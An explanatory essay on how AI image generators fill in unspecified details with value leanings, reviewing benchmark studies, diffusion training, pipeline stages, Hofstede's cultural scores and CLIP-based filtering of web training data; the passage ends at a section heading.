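# Whose values AI image generators express, and how those values reach viewers

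## What it means for an image generator to have values

An image generator is software that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. People now use image generators in marketing, teaching and storytelling. A neural network called the image model draws the picture. The company that runs the product adds filters, house rules and, often, a language model that edits the prompt before drawing starts. No prompt describes everything in a picture, so the generator fills in the rest, and the details it adds can favour some people's values over those of others.

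*Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces its benchmark, a standard set of test prompts, with the example "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom". One picture could show the teacher lecturing from the front while the students raise their hands and wait for permission to speak. Another could show the teacher leaning in to listen to a pupil who is talking. Both are faithful to the prompt, since each shows a teacher and students communicating in a classroom. But the first shows the teacher in authority over the students, while the second shows a pupil whose views matter. Some parents would call the first orderly and the second slack, while others would find the first cold, and nothing in the prompt favours either view.

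A writer can get out of this. "Some teachers lecture and others mostly listen" is a perfectly good sentence, and nobody could photograph it. De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, draw the same contrast between two sorts of AI: a language model can describe several ways of being successful in a single answer, while an image model has to produce one coherent scene, with a particular person doing a particular thing in a particular place. (A grid of four pictures only moves the problem into each panel.)

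Short of a safety refusal, a generator always returns an image, even for a word that was not in its training data. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in Midjourney, a commercial generator. Among more than 750,000 images, they found near-identical pictures for unrelated prompts. These pictures are an extreme case of a default, meaning whatever a generator tends to show that the prompt does not specify.

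Most defaults are harmless. When someone asks for "a photo of flowers", the generator picks a colour, and few people will mind which. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) starts from that example, then points out that the same mechanism produces men for professional roles and repeatedly produces Donald Trump for "USA President".

### Values without beliefs

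An image generator has embedded values when it consistently fills in what prompts leave open in a way that favours one side of a contrast on which people differ, such as equality or hierarchy, the individual or the group, or enjoyment or restraint. A value orientation is a leaning of this kind that is visible in a picture. Lyu and colleagues call a prompt value-neutral when it describes a situation without saying which orientation the picture should show. If the resulting images consistently show one orientation, they call this visual value leakage.

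One image of a teacher lecturing doesn't establish a stable leaning, because the next image from the same prompt might show the teacher listening. If a hundred images split about evenly between the two, the generator has no leaning on that point, but it does have one if ninety show the teacher listening or ninety show the teacher lecturing.

Saying that an image generator has values doesn't imply that the software believes in equality, or in anything else. The values are a pattern across many pictures, like a slant in a newspaper's photo archive. Lyu and colleagues count only visible actions, arrangements, objects and readable text, and they don't infer the inner attitudes even of the people pictured. "Values" is too grand a word for the software alone, which can be biased without valuing anything, but the word fits because of the people who shape and view the pictures. Human choices, often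 made for quite other reasons, produced the pattern, and people who dislike it usually do so because it conflicts with their values.

Several other faults of generated pictures look similar, and they need different remedies.

An error can be checked against a right answer. If the prompt asks for a Polish parade and the flags have red on top, the image shows Indonesia's flag, and the mistake doesn't reflect anyone's values. Some errors are visible only to people who know the setting. *CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) describes an image of a Hindu wedding that has a bride and groom but no sacred fire or priest, neither of which the prompt mentioned.

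Demographic skew concerns who appears. When De Rosa Palmini and colleagues asked four image models for "a successful person", 81.2% of the pictures showed a man. A developer could bring that figure to 50% and leave the values where they were, with equal numbers of men and women all sitting at office desks. (The people whose answers served as a comparison also connected success with athletic training and exams.)

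A stereotype is a fixed association between a group and some feature. Lyu and colleagues mention an audit in which prompts that named a nationality produced images of people doing everyday activities in traditional dress.

Style is how a picture is rendered, such as in watercolour or as a photograph, with soft morning light or hard flash. A picture of a teacher lecturing and a picture of a teacher listening can have the same style.

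Skew, stereotype and value orientation overlap. A generator that usually depicts success as a man in a suit at a desk shows all three. It still helps to know which of them a study measured, because a generator can do well on one and badly on another.

### How a model learns to draw

Many current image models are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, give the standard account. During training, the software takes a picture (in practice a compressed version of it, $z_0$) and mixes in random noise:

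$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, and the numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much of the picture survives at noise level $t$. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its prediction and the noise that was added. To predict the noise well over millions of pictures, the network has to learn which things usually appear together. If most captions about classrooms came with a picture of a teacher at a blackboard, then assuming there is a blackboard behind the noise usually makes the prediction more accurate.

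Making a new picture, called sampling, runs the process backwards. The software starts from pure noise. Although there is no picture underneath, the network still predicts the noise, using the prompt as the caption, and the software removes a portion of it. After a few dozen repetitions, a picture is left. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so each prompt has many possible pictures. Some are much more likely than others, and a generator's embedded values are properties of this distribution.

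Some generators work differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an autoregressive model, unlike the company's earlier DALL·E, which is a diffusion model. An autoregressive model builds the image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. The finished picture is just as specific, so the problem of the two classrooms remains.

There is some evidence on when, during sampling, the unrequested details settle. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to read the internal activity of an image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, partway through its 28 steps, and to answer questions about the final picture. Some questions concerned details absent from the prompt, such as the colour of the letter in a picture of "capital letter a". The reader could answer questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint nearly as well at step 6 as at step 21, while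 for clothing, hair, colours and textures it improved a good deal along the way. If that carries over to the classroom, the place where the teacher stands is settled well before the teacher's clothes are. (A caution: when the reader fails early on, the detail may already be there in a form it can't pick up.)

Zaleska and colleagues studied where in the model unrequested attributes form, rather than when. In an older version of Stable Diffusion, they could distinguish attributes such as gender more easily after the layers that relate parts of the picture to one another than after the layers that bring in the text. So these attributes seem to form mostly in the layers that compose the picture, and less in those that process the prompt.

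### The stages, and who chooses at each

A leaning can enter at other stages besides training and sampling. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the team built its image model, including the instructions for its prompt rewriter, which makes it a useful running example. The stages below are in order.

1. Developers collect pictures and pair each with a caption. The Lens team used about 800 million pairs from public, private and synthetic collections, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write the captions, at 109 words on average. The recipe in *Nucleus-Image* (2026) keeps some captions from the web: a CLIP-based score (CLIP is a model that scores how well an image and a text match) determines whether the original text stays, gets an AI rewrite or goes. The choices here belong to whoever made and published the pictures, to the developers who picked the collections, and to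 the builders of the captioning model, whose output may call the same scene "a lesson" or "a discussion".

2. Filtering removes pictures that developers don't want, and *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, lists aggressive filtering as a recurring strategy in leading systems. It can remove most of a collection: in *Fanar 2.0* (2026), on an Arabic AI system, about 37% of the images were left, or roughly 480,000. The Lens team ran nine filters, among them one for sexual content, one for blur and an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores a picture's beauty or quality without looking at the prompt. Developers choose the tests and the cut-offs. Some tests are openly value-laden, like the "political-sensitivity" score that helps select fine-tuning images in *SeFi-Image* (2026). Somebody had to settle what counts as sensitive.

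3. Training fits the network to the pairs that remain. Developers choose the network's size, the mix of data and the length of the run. They don't specify how a teacher behaves; that comes from the pairs.

4. Preference tuning is further training that makes the model produce pictures with higher scores. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, collected human preference ratings and built separate reward models (scoring models) from them for beauty, for fit to the prompt and for portraits. The Lens team had GPT-4.1 write criteria for each of the 8,406 prompts used in this training and GPT-4.1-mini mark each picture 1 or 0 against them. So the choosers are paid raters and the people who instruct them, or else another company's language model.

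5. Prompt rewriting comes once a user has typed something. A language model expands the prompt into a fuller one, following the developers' instructions and its own defaults. The Lens team's instructions forbid words like "maybe" and "or", so the rewriter can't pass an open question along. Their worked example for "A family portrait" is a father, a mother, a teenage daughter and a young son in a sunlit garden. The same instructions tell the rewriter not to alter the user's meaning, and presumably nobody on the team thought it had. The Qwen Team trained their rewriter by stripping details such as lighting and background out of long captions and having it learn to put them back. OpenAI has something comparable in the "thinking mode" of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which turns a basic prompt into a researched final image.

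6. Sampling draws one picture from the spread. Chance picks the starting noise. Developers set the number of steps (20 for *Lens*) and how hard the prompt pulls on the result, and the user can throw the picture away and try again.

7. Output checks come last. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model screens requests before generation begins, and a second model inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. The people who write the company's content policy choose what counts as a violation.

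A photo agency, a web publisher, an engineer setting a blur threshold, a hurried rater and a language model asked for vivid detail each shift the odds a little that a pictured teacher will be listening rather than lecturing, though none of them chooses between the two. A later stage can strengthen or cancel an earlier one's effect. Responsibility is therefore hard to assign from the pictures alone, and harder still for commercial products. OpenAI, for example, describes its training data in one sentence, as a mix of public internet material, partners' data, and what users and human trainers supply or generate.

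### User, viewer and person depicted

Whether a leaning is a problem depends on whether one takes the perspective of the user, the viewer or the people depicted. The user types the prompt, and the viewer sees the picture later, often without knowing the prompt. The software usually invents the person depicted, so the interests at stake are those of the group the picture portrays.

Suppose a fundraiser at a London charity asks for "children at a village school in Malawi" and gets bare feet, torn shirts and a cracked wall. The fundraiser, who is the user, may be delighted, because pictures like that might well bring in money. The donors who see the advertisement are the viewers. They want a reason to give, but they also have an interest in knowing what such schools are really like, and they can't tell that the torn shirts came from the generator and not from the charity's knowledge of the school.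 The families of real pupils in Malawi didn't write the prompt and may never see the advertisement, but strangers will now imagine their children in rags. The families might have preferred a picture of ironed uniforms and a child doing a sum correctly at the blackboard. This is a representational harm, which means the harm is in how a picture portrays a group, apart from any money or services the group gains or loses, and in this case the group may even gain money.

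A generator that made exactly what the fundraiser wanted would do nothing for those families, and one that followed the families' wishes might cost the charity donations. The conflict isn't inevitable, because the user, the viewer and the person depicted can be the same person, as when a Malawian teacher makes a poster for her own classroom.

The distinction also affects how to read the research, because a study's results depend on whom the researchers asked. Nayak and colleagues wanted judgements from people inside the culture shown, so they recruited raters who were born in the country, held its nationality and had spent most of their childhood there. Those raters can judge whether an image of a wedding looks right to people from that culture, but not what a viewer abroad will conclude from it.

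## Which values the images express, and how this is measured

Researchers have to decide which leanings to look for before they can find one in a hundred classroom pictures. Lyu and colleagues took theirs from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared national cultures using surveys of IBM employees from 1967 and 1973. Hofstede's scheme later grew to six scales, called dimensions, and neither end of a scale is better than the other.

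- Power distance is how far people accept unequal authority. At the high end, a boss or a father is entitled to deference. At the low end, juniors have the standing to contribute and to object.
- Individualism versus collectivism concerns whose business a decision is: the person's own, or partly that of a lasting group such as the family.
- Achievement versus care sets winning and advancement against well-being and relationships. (Hofstede's own name for it was masculinity versus femininity.)
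- Uncertainty avoidance is the need for definite answers and fixed procedures. People at the low end can live with ambiguity.
- Long-term orientation means working for later returns and adapting traditions when that is practical. Its opposite is a preference for quick returns and established expectations.
- Indulgence versus restraint concerns whether people enjoy themselves freely or let norms and duties hold them back.

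### Prompts that leave the question open

Lyu and colleagues built their benchmark, VisionValueBench, from 2,953 questions that earlier researchers had written to test language models on the same six scales. Each question came with two answers, one for each end of a scale. A language model removed the answers, kept the issue (how teachers and students should communicate, for instance) and turned it into a scene. The scene had to involve a value without favoring either end of its scale, and the difference between the two ends had to be visible in one still picture.

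Some scales are hard to show in an image, because a photograph can't show what somebody thinks about the future. The researchers therefore chose situations in which somebody acts. One prompt for long-term orientation describes a person acting on their choice between a balanced diet and eating whatever they like. One generator drew a woman holding a balanced meal, with chocolate and fried snacks untouched beside her. Another drew a woman cutting into a burger next to an untouched plate of salmon.

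A prompt is a poor test of an image generator's values if its wording already favours one value. Any faithful picture of "a person indulging in their favorite dessert", for example, shows indulgence. Another prompt had a manager rewarding either an individual or a team, which is neutral about individualism, but the reward was for "excellent work performance", which favours achievement. Two AI models screened every scene for this problem, people reviewed the scenes the models flagged, and 2,773 remained. Because generating images is expensive, the researchers tested a random 960 of these, 160 for each scale.

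The study covers six image generators. Three are commercial: Google's Nano Banana 2, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6-Flash. The other three, HiDream-O1, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, have downloadable weights. All six received English and Chinese prompts, and the commercial three also received Hindi and Thai ones. Some prompts ended with a sentence such as "Set the scene in China." The main results include the effects of each generator's prompt rewriting, so they describe whole products and not image models alone.

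### From a picture to a score

Three AI models from different companies examined each picture. Each one listed visible evidence for either end of the scale, such as a teacher leaning towards a pupil who is speaking. The researchers pooled the lists and removed the names of the models that had written them. Then each model checked every item on two points: whether it is really in the picture, and whether it supports the value orientation in that situation. A picture supports an orientation if at least two of the three models accept some evidence for it. The models judge the two ends of a scale separately, so a picture can support A only, B only, both or neither. The score for a generator on one scale is

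$$S = \frac{a - b}{a + b + m}$$

where $a$ is the number of pictures that support only A, $b$ the number that support only B, and $m$ the number of mixed pictures, which support both.

Suppose that 60 pictures support only A, 25 support only B and 15 support both. Then S = (60 − 25) / 100 = 0.35. S leaves out pictures that support neither. It runs from −1 to +1 and reflects how often an orientation appears, not how strongly. Different sets of pictures can also have the same S. A generator with 35 pictures that support only A, none that support only B and 65 that support both would also get 0.35.

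Some pictures support both ends of a value dimension. MAI-Image-2.6-Flash often turns a scene into a poster with slogans. In its picture of a festival under new, inexperienced management, a screen displays a message asking visitors to trust the team, and a doubtful visitor stands in front of it with a cup that reads "We'll see." On uncertainty avoidance, 269 of this generator's pictures supported only the high end, 316 only the low end and 138 both, which gives S = −0.065. Another 221 supported neither.

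To check the AI verdicts, nine volunteers with backgrounds in China, India, the United States and Korea reviewed 60 images, three people to an image. The verdicts matched the human majority in 84.2% of judgements. About 55% would have matched by chance, given how often each side answered yes. Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.65. The volunteers agreed with one another at about the same level (0.62, on a related measure), so the AI models did roughly as well as another person would have.

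This result is decent, but the volunteers worked mainly from evidence that AI models had listed. They could add their own but added only 17 items, and anything that neither they nor the models looked for would have gone unnoticed. The models also caught only 187 of the 286 cases where people found support for an orientation, though they rarely reported anything that people rejected. These misses hardly change S if they fall equally on both ends of a scale, but would skew it toward indulgence if the models miss restraint more often. Sixty images are too few to tell which is the case.

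AI judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong, so agreement between models should be treated cautiously as evidence of accuracy. Lyu and colleagues showed people and models 60 pairs of pictures and asked which picture in each pair expressed a value more strongly. Most people said the two were about the same in 30 pairs, while most models said so in only 5. The models agreed with one another more (74%) than with the human majority (38%). For this reason, S does not measure how strongly a picture expresses a value.

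### The profile the generators share

The table shows the range of S across the six generators, pooling English and Chinese prompts with and without a named country. A positive S means the images lean towards the end named in the first column. The other columns show survey-based country scores from 0 to 100, which Lyu and colleagues list in their appendix.

| Scale (positive end) | S, lowest to highest | United States | China | India | Thailand |
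|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High power distance | −0.79 to −0.60 | 40 | 80 | 77 | 64 |
| Individualism | −0.02 to +0.34 | 60 | 43 | 24 | 19 |
| Achievement | −0.21 to −0.06 | 62 | 66 | 56 | 34 |
| High uncertainty avoidance | −0.07 to +0.28 | 46 | 30 | 40 | 64 |
| Long-term orientation | +0.60 to +0.72 | 50 | 77 | 51 | 67 |
| Indulgence | +0.53 to +0.80 | 68 | 24 | 26 | 45 |

Three of these leanings are strong: equality over hierarchy, later returns over quick ones, and enjoyment over restraint. When few pictures are mixed, an S of −0.7 means about 85 egalitarian pictures for every 15 hierarchical ones. Asked to draw a family setting the rules for their home, all six generators showed parents and children working them out together.

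The preferences on the remaining three scales are much weaker. Lyu and colleagues describe a consistent preference on all six scales, which is more than their table supports. The leaning towards care is small for every generator. Individualism is close to zero for MAI and GPT-Image-2, and if all three judges have to agree instead of two, all three commercial generators lean slightly towards collectivism. The result for uncertainty avoidance depends on the method. With the fuller method, five of the six generators favour high uncertainty avoidance. With a simpler one, in which the AI models listed possible evidence from the prompt before seeing any picture, five favour low. The fuller method is probably more accurate, because the simpler one caught only 2 of the 16 cases that people had found, but it's still hard to conclude much from this scale.

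The main results use one image per prompt. To check whether another image would change them, the researchers had three of the generators make five images for each of 240 English prompts. When the prompts named no country, 87 of the 90 resulting scores kept the direction they had in the main results. Two images from the same prompt expressed opposite orientations in fewer than 5% of cases.

Changing the language of the prompt had very little effect on the scores. The typical score differed by 0.07 between English and Chinese prompts, on a scale two units wide, and no leaning changed direction. The figures for Hindi and Thai were similar for the three commercial generators.

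*Navigating Cultural Chasms* (Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues, 2023) tested six older image models in ten languages using CulText2I, a collection of 200 short concepts such as "a photo of food". It placed the pictures on scales such as modern versus ancient, both by measuring how well CLIP matched each picture to a phrase like "a photo with modernity aspects" and by asking a vision model which features the picture had more of. Pictures from Hindi, Arabic and Chinese prompts leaned traditional, while those from English, German, Russian and Hebrew prompts leaned rational. With one model, adding a single Arabic, Russian or German letter to a prompt for a king changed the king's apparent culture.

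Several things could explain the difference. Ventura and colleagues averaged over translated prompts and English ones that named a nationality, so part of their language effect comes from naming a nationality. Their method was also rougher, and the vision model matched the human majority on 74.8% of images for modern versus ancient but only 60.6% for critical versus kind. The models themselves may also have changed. In the older study, models whose text component had learned to treat translations as equivalent showed smaller differences between cultures. A generator that interprets a Chinese prompt as accurately as an English one may draw the same picture for both. Better comprehension would then give Chinese users no more influence over the values in the picture.

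Naming a country has a larger effect. Compared with a US setting, a Chinese setting raised power distance by 0.31 on average with English prompts and by 0.28 with Chinese ones. Individualism fell by 0.22 and 0.18, respectively. A rise of 0.31 is equivalent to roughly 15 in every 100 pictures switching from equality to hierarchy, which is noticeable but not enough to lift a score of −0.7 above zero. Indian and Thai settings also raised power distance and lowered individualism.

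One pair of pictures shows such a switch. When the prompt named no country, Nano Banana 2 drew a guest and a higher-ranking host chatting face to face. When the prompt named China, it drew the guest bowing slightly and offering something with both hands to an older host in a Zhongshan suit (the buttoned jacket that Mao wore). The scoring rules count the bow as evidence, but not the clothing. S can't show whether the bow reflects how Chinese guests behave or the generator's stereotype of them.

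### Whose profile is it?

There is some evidence that the values are American. Adding "Set the scene in the United States" to English prompts produced no statistically clear change in any of the 36 scores (six generators on six scales), while naming China instead clearly changed seven. So an English prompt that names no country gives pictures much like those the generators make for the United States. The contrast mostly disappears with Chinese prompts, where naming either country clearly changed only one score.

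This shows what generators produce when asked for America, but surveys of Americans give different results. The United States scores 62, on the achievement side, while the pictures lean towards care. It is exactly in the middle on long-term orientation, while the pictures lean strongly one way, and slightly below the middle on uncertainty avoidance. With 50 as the dividing line, the typical generator in the fuller evaluation matches the United States on three of the six scales. It also matches Thailand on three, so this level of agreement doesn't show that the pictures express distinctively American values.

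By the same crude count, China and India each match on only one scale, long-term orientation, and India does so by a single point. The profile is therefore further from the survey profiles of the world's two most populous countries than from the American one, but that doesn't make it American. The appendix covers only four countries, none of them in Europe, so a country outside it may match more closely.

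Counting matches like this assumes that 50 on the country scale corresponds to zero on S, and there is no good reason to think so. The Culture Factor, the consultancy that publishes the country scores, warns in its *Frequently asked questions* that a score means nothing without another country for comparison. A 60 is individualist next to a 43 and collectivist next to an 80. The benchmark has no such comparison for its images. A set of real photographs from the four countries, scored in the same way, would help, because nobody knows what S a typical Chinese or American photo album would get.

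The country scores also have problems. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) distinguishes three competing sets of scores associated with Hofstede. The Culture Factor, a consultancy, mixes them. In 2023 it adopted newer scores for individualism and long-term orientation, based on the work of Hofstede's former collaborator Michael Minkov, and kept the older ones for the other four scales. On the new scores, individualism no longer divides West from East. Northwestern Europe scores highest, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian countries score lowest, and East Asian countries have moved towards the middle or beyond it, close to the United States. The American score fell, which the consultancy says may be because inequality has grown and because the old IBM sample was mostly white.

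Hofstede's son Gert Jan maintains a rival website, where *Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool* objects to the mixture. It argues that the new individualism is a different concept with the old name, and that it yields results few observers would accept, such as Japan being more individualist than the United States.

Komisarof and Akaliyski report that Minkov keeps only two of Hofstede's six scales. He merged power distance into individualism because countries that are high on one tend to be low on the other. He dropped uncertainty avoidance and achievement versus care because he found them internally inconsistent and impossible to replicate, and his recent work also leaves out indulgence. In *Individualism–Collectivism*, Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues observe that later research has produced no widely accepted alternative to Hofstede's individualism scores, and they offer their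 own index.

These problems seriously weaken the comparison with countries. The basic observation about the pictures still holds, because the AI judges worked from definitions and never used the country scores. A picture of children helping to write the house rules shows them having a say, whether or not power distance is a sound way to rank nations. If Minkov is right, equality and individualism go together among countries, but the pictures are strongly egalitarian and barely individualist. This weakly suggests that they don't follow any one nation's pattern.

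Some of the profile may also come from the prompts. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that even when a prompt leaves a question open, one answer can be easier to draw than the other. It is simple to show someone working patiently towards a goal, but someone who prefers quick returns may just look busy in a still picture.

### One scene for each value

De Rosa Palmini and colleagues named a value in the prompt and looked at which scenes the image models produced for it, rather than which side of a contrast the pictures favour.

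Their list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory sorts values into ten types, including achievement, hedonism, tradition and benevolence. Schwartz arranged the types in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Each type contains more specific values, such as being successful or helpful. The researchers took these, added some near-synonyms to make 70, and wrote a positive and a negative prompt for each, such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person". Four image models (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.2 9B, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) each made 50 pictures for each of the 140 prompts, 28,000 in all.

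A vision model then described each picture: who is in it, what they are wearing, what objects are present, where they are and what they are doing. Software grouped similar descriptions and found 121 recurring scenes. To measure variety, the researchers used the effective number of scenes,

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pictures that show scene $i$. Four equally common scenes give N = 4. If one scene takes 97% and three others take 1% each, N is only about 1.06, because the rare scenes barely count.

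Across the four models, 62.8% of the pictures for success showed a man in a suit at an office desk. That share alone adds 0.628² ≈ 0.394 to the sum of squared shares, so N for the combined pictures can't exceed 1 / 0.394, or about 2.5, even if each of the other pictures showed a unique scene. Taken separately, the models ranged from N = 1.00 for FLUX.2, which put all 50 of its successful people in the same scene, to 6.72 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, with Qwen-Image at 1.37 and Gemini at 4.55.

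N averaged 4.69 across all the positive values, but fell to 3.50 when the researchers merged scenes that differed only in details such as who was at the desk. These absolute figures depend on how finely the software divides scenes. The ranking is more reliable. Two other vision models largely reproduced it, with Stable Diffusion again the most varied model and achievement the type of value with the least variety.

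The researchers compared the models' images with an existing survey in which 227 people in the UK and 214 in India listed typical situations where a given value matters. Across the 21 values that both sources covered, the effective number of situations was 15.20 in people's answers and 3.46 in the images. For success, athletic training made up 11.9% of people's answers, exams 8.0% and career advancement 5.3%, while 70.2% of the images showed office work. For daring, people mentioned hiking, travel and nightlife, while 75% of the images showed somebody hiking on a mountain.

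The comparison is biased against the models, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. Each person had to give at least two situations for a value, which encourages variety, while each picture was a separate attempt at the same prompt. People were also asked where a value matters, rather than what a successful person looks like. If fifty illustrators each drew one successful person, many might well draw someone in a suit. Still, the models' average fell below the human range for all 21 values, and the models can draw other scenes when a prompt describes them.

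### Who gets to be wise, free or successful

Men appeared in 60.6% of the pictures for positive prompts and women in 30.6%. Prompts about being creative or ambitious produced mostly pictures of men (86.7% and 82.3%), while prompts about freedom, pleasure and enjoying life more often produced pictures of women. The three most common scenes for pleasure, which together made up 57.8% of its pictures, were women in swimwear on a beach, women in silk robes with wine, and women drinking cocktails by the sea.

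Adults appeared in 91.4% of the positive pictures. Older people appeared in 5.2%, mostly to represent wisdom, humility or respect for tradition, and were often praying or reading in a library. Children appeared with adults in pictures of help and care, but almost never as the successful or free person. Scenes with the clothing or tools of jobs such as nursing, cooking or building made up only 1.7% of the total.

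For the negative prompts, the male share rose to 84.8%. Schwartz's theory doesn't really support the labels "positive" and "negative", because the opposite of a value in his circle is another value. The figure therefore doesn't mean that men stood for everything bad. The negative prompts include "a secular person", "a cautious person" and "a reserved person", none of which is an insult. "A conforming person" is a negative prompt for self-direction, while "a conformist person" is a positive one for conformity. Results for individual prompts are more informative than the total. About a fifth of the pictures of an unsuccessful person showed signs of destitution, such as torn clothes or ruins, although most people who fail at something are not destitute.

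The person is alone in 89.0% of the positive pictures, and in 62.8% even for benevolence, which is about caring for people close to you. The researchers' prompts asked for "a person", which explains some of this pattern but not most of it. When they asked instead for "an image representing success", and did the same for the other values, the share of solitary figures fell from 90.4% to 78.4%.

De Rosa Palmini and colleagues call the resulting worldview individualistic, whereas Lyu and colleagues found individualism weak or absent. The results are compatible because the studies counted different things. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues found that image models leave other people out. Lyu and colleagues used VisionValueBench, which counts a picture as individualistic only if it shows that a choice belongs to the person and not to the group. Being alone isn't enough, since a woman alone on a mountain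 may have been sent by her family. When the pictures involved a decision between self and group, they favoured the self only slightly.

### A smile at dinner

If a generator draws a family meal with everyone beaming, the image could show a household where pleasure is welcome, which would count as indulgence. The people could also just be smiling because that is what people do for photos.

Under Lyu and colleagues' rules, smiles, luxury and entertainment don't establish indulgence by themselves. The judges need to see people freely pursuing or welcoming enjoyment. The researchers also scored each picture only on the scale for which they had written its prompt. One prompt about individualism described a person at a holiday destination of their choice. All 36 pictures supported indulgence, but they didn't count towards the indulgence score.

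The rules help, but a judge deciding whether enjoyment is welcome at a table will still look at the faces, and generators seem to tend towards pleasant faces whatever the prompt. To check their method, the researchers wrote prompts that spelled out one orientation and tested whether the judges could recover it. One asked for a nervous speaker reading word for word from a script while the family watched anxiously. FLUX.2 and HiDream both drew a composed speaker and a calm audience. Because the prompt specified how everyone felt, these images more likely reflect a tendency to draw people at ease than a default attitude toward uncertainty.

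In the same check, the judges correctly identified the requested orientation in 64% of pictures for indulgence versus restraint and 56% for uncertainty avoidance, compared with 74% to 90% on the other four scales. Some of those failures occurred because the judges misread the picture, and others because the generator didn't draw what was requested. If generators have trouble drawing restraint even on request, an indulgence score between +0.53 and +0.80 partly reflects a convention of cheerful photography. This doubt applies less to the strong result for equality, because the rules exclude friendliness as evidence and require a sign that the junior person's contribution counts.

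A cleaner test would use meals where smiling is out of place, such as supper after a funeral. If the relatives in the images still smiled, the smiles at ordinary dinners would be poor evidence of indulgence.

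## How training data and its filtering set the defaults

The smiles in generated images may simply come from the training photographs. People tend not to photograph dinners that go badly, and a model trained on millions of photographs of happy dinners will draw happy ones. What a model learns depends on which pictures are online, who wrote their captions and which pictures pass the developers' filters.

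Outsiders can check this for only a few collections. LAION, a non-profit founded in 2021 by the German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann, compiled LAION-5B, a list of 5.86 billion links to web images with their captions. Early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion were trained on images from this list. DataComp, an academic benchmark for comparing ways of filtering such data, includes CommonPool, an unfiltered pool of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs.

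### From web page to caption

Both collections start from Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages. Software searches the pages' code for images and takes each image's alternative text (alt text), the description that a blind person's screen reader reads aloud, as its caption. The people who made the web pages therefore wrote the original captions.

Many page makers write alt text badly or not at all. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text. Of the images that did, 10.9% had something useless, such as the word "blank". Site owners also write alt text to improve their search rankings. A school contributes nothing to the pool of training data if it has no website, or if its website shows its pupils without alt text.

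The next step is to remove pairs whose caption doesn't fit the picture. Developers often use CLIP for this. It turns the image into one list of numbers, $u$, and the caption into another, $v$, and the filter keeps the pair if the two lists point in similar enough directions:

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} \geq t$$

The DataComp researchers kept only image-text pairs with a similarity score of at least 0.243 from one version of CLIP, which was the top 30% of pairs. LAION's filtering cut about 50 billion pairs to 5.86 billion. The choice of scoring model matters because OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs with English text and never released those pairs. OpenAI's documentation also ruled out using CLIP in deployed products.

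### Who gets through

Hong and colleagues ran the CLIP filter on a sample of 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool and compared the share of each kind of picture that passed. They had to guess who was in the pictures from caption words, web addresses and face-analysis software, all of which lead to some errors.

48% of English captions passed the filter, compared with 30% of all pairs, so English rose from 35.5% of the original pool to roughly 57% of what was left. Only about a fifth of the captions in other languages passed, and Spanish, Dutch and French had the highest pass rates among them. Pictures from Western countries' web domains also passed more often than pictures from elsewhere. The gap between countries shrank but didn't always vanish when the researchers looked at English captions alone, so much of the Western tilt seems to come from CLIP handling other languages poorly.

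Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. The researchers also checked gender, using about 11,000 images in which Amazon's face-analysis software had found exactly one face. There were 42% more male faces than female ones before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for when a filter removes a larger share of a group that was already scarce.

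Suppose a million pictures include 20,000 of a certain group, or 2%. If a filter keeps 20% of the group's pictures and 40% of the rest, 4,000 of the remaining 396,000 pictures show the group, or about 1%. A second filter with the same pass rates would reduce the share to about 0.5%. For a small group, each filter multiplies the share by roughly the ratio of the two pass rates, so filters that don't look drastic individually can greatly reduce the share together.

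Exclusion amplification, in which filtering removes underrepresented groups at higher rates, doesn't always occur. Faces that CLIP associated with white people made up about two-thirds of the faces in the pool, yet they passed the filter less often than faces it associated with Black or Latino people. Faces it associated with Asian people passed least often. The gender pattern also reversed among people under 20, with girls both more numerous than boys and more likely to pass.

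Some groups' pictures may pass less often because they come from sites with worse alt text, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. The filter is meant to remove bad captions, so the pass rates don't prove that CLIP is prejudiced against a group. The training set is the same either way, but the remedies differ, because a fairer filter would still remove a picture whose caption is "blank".

Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any website type, 20 percentage points above the next. This makes sense because agencies that sell pictures through search need captions that match them. But stock photographs are staged for buyers, and a photographer who hopes to sell "family having dinner" to an insurance company has good reason to ask for smiles. This could be one source of the indulgence that Lyu and colleagues measured, though nobody seems to have tested it.

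### A filter for beauty

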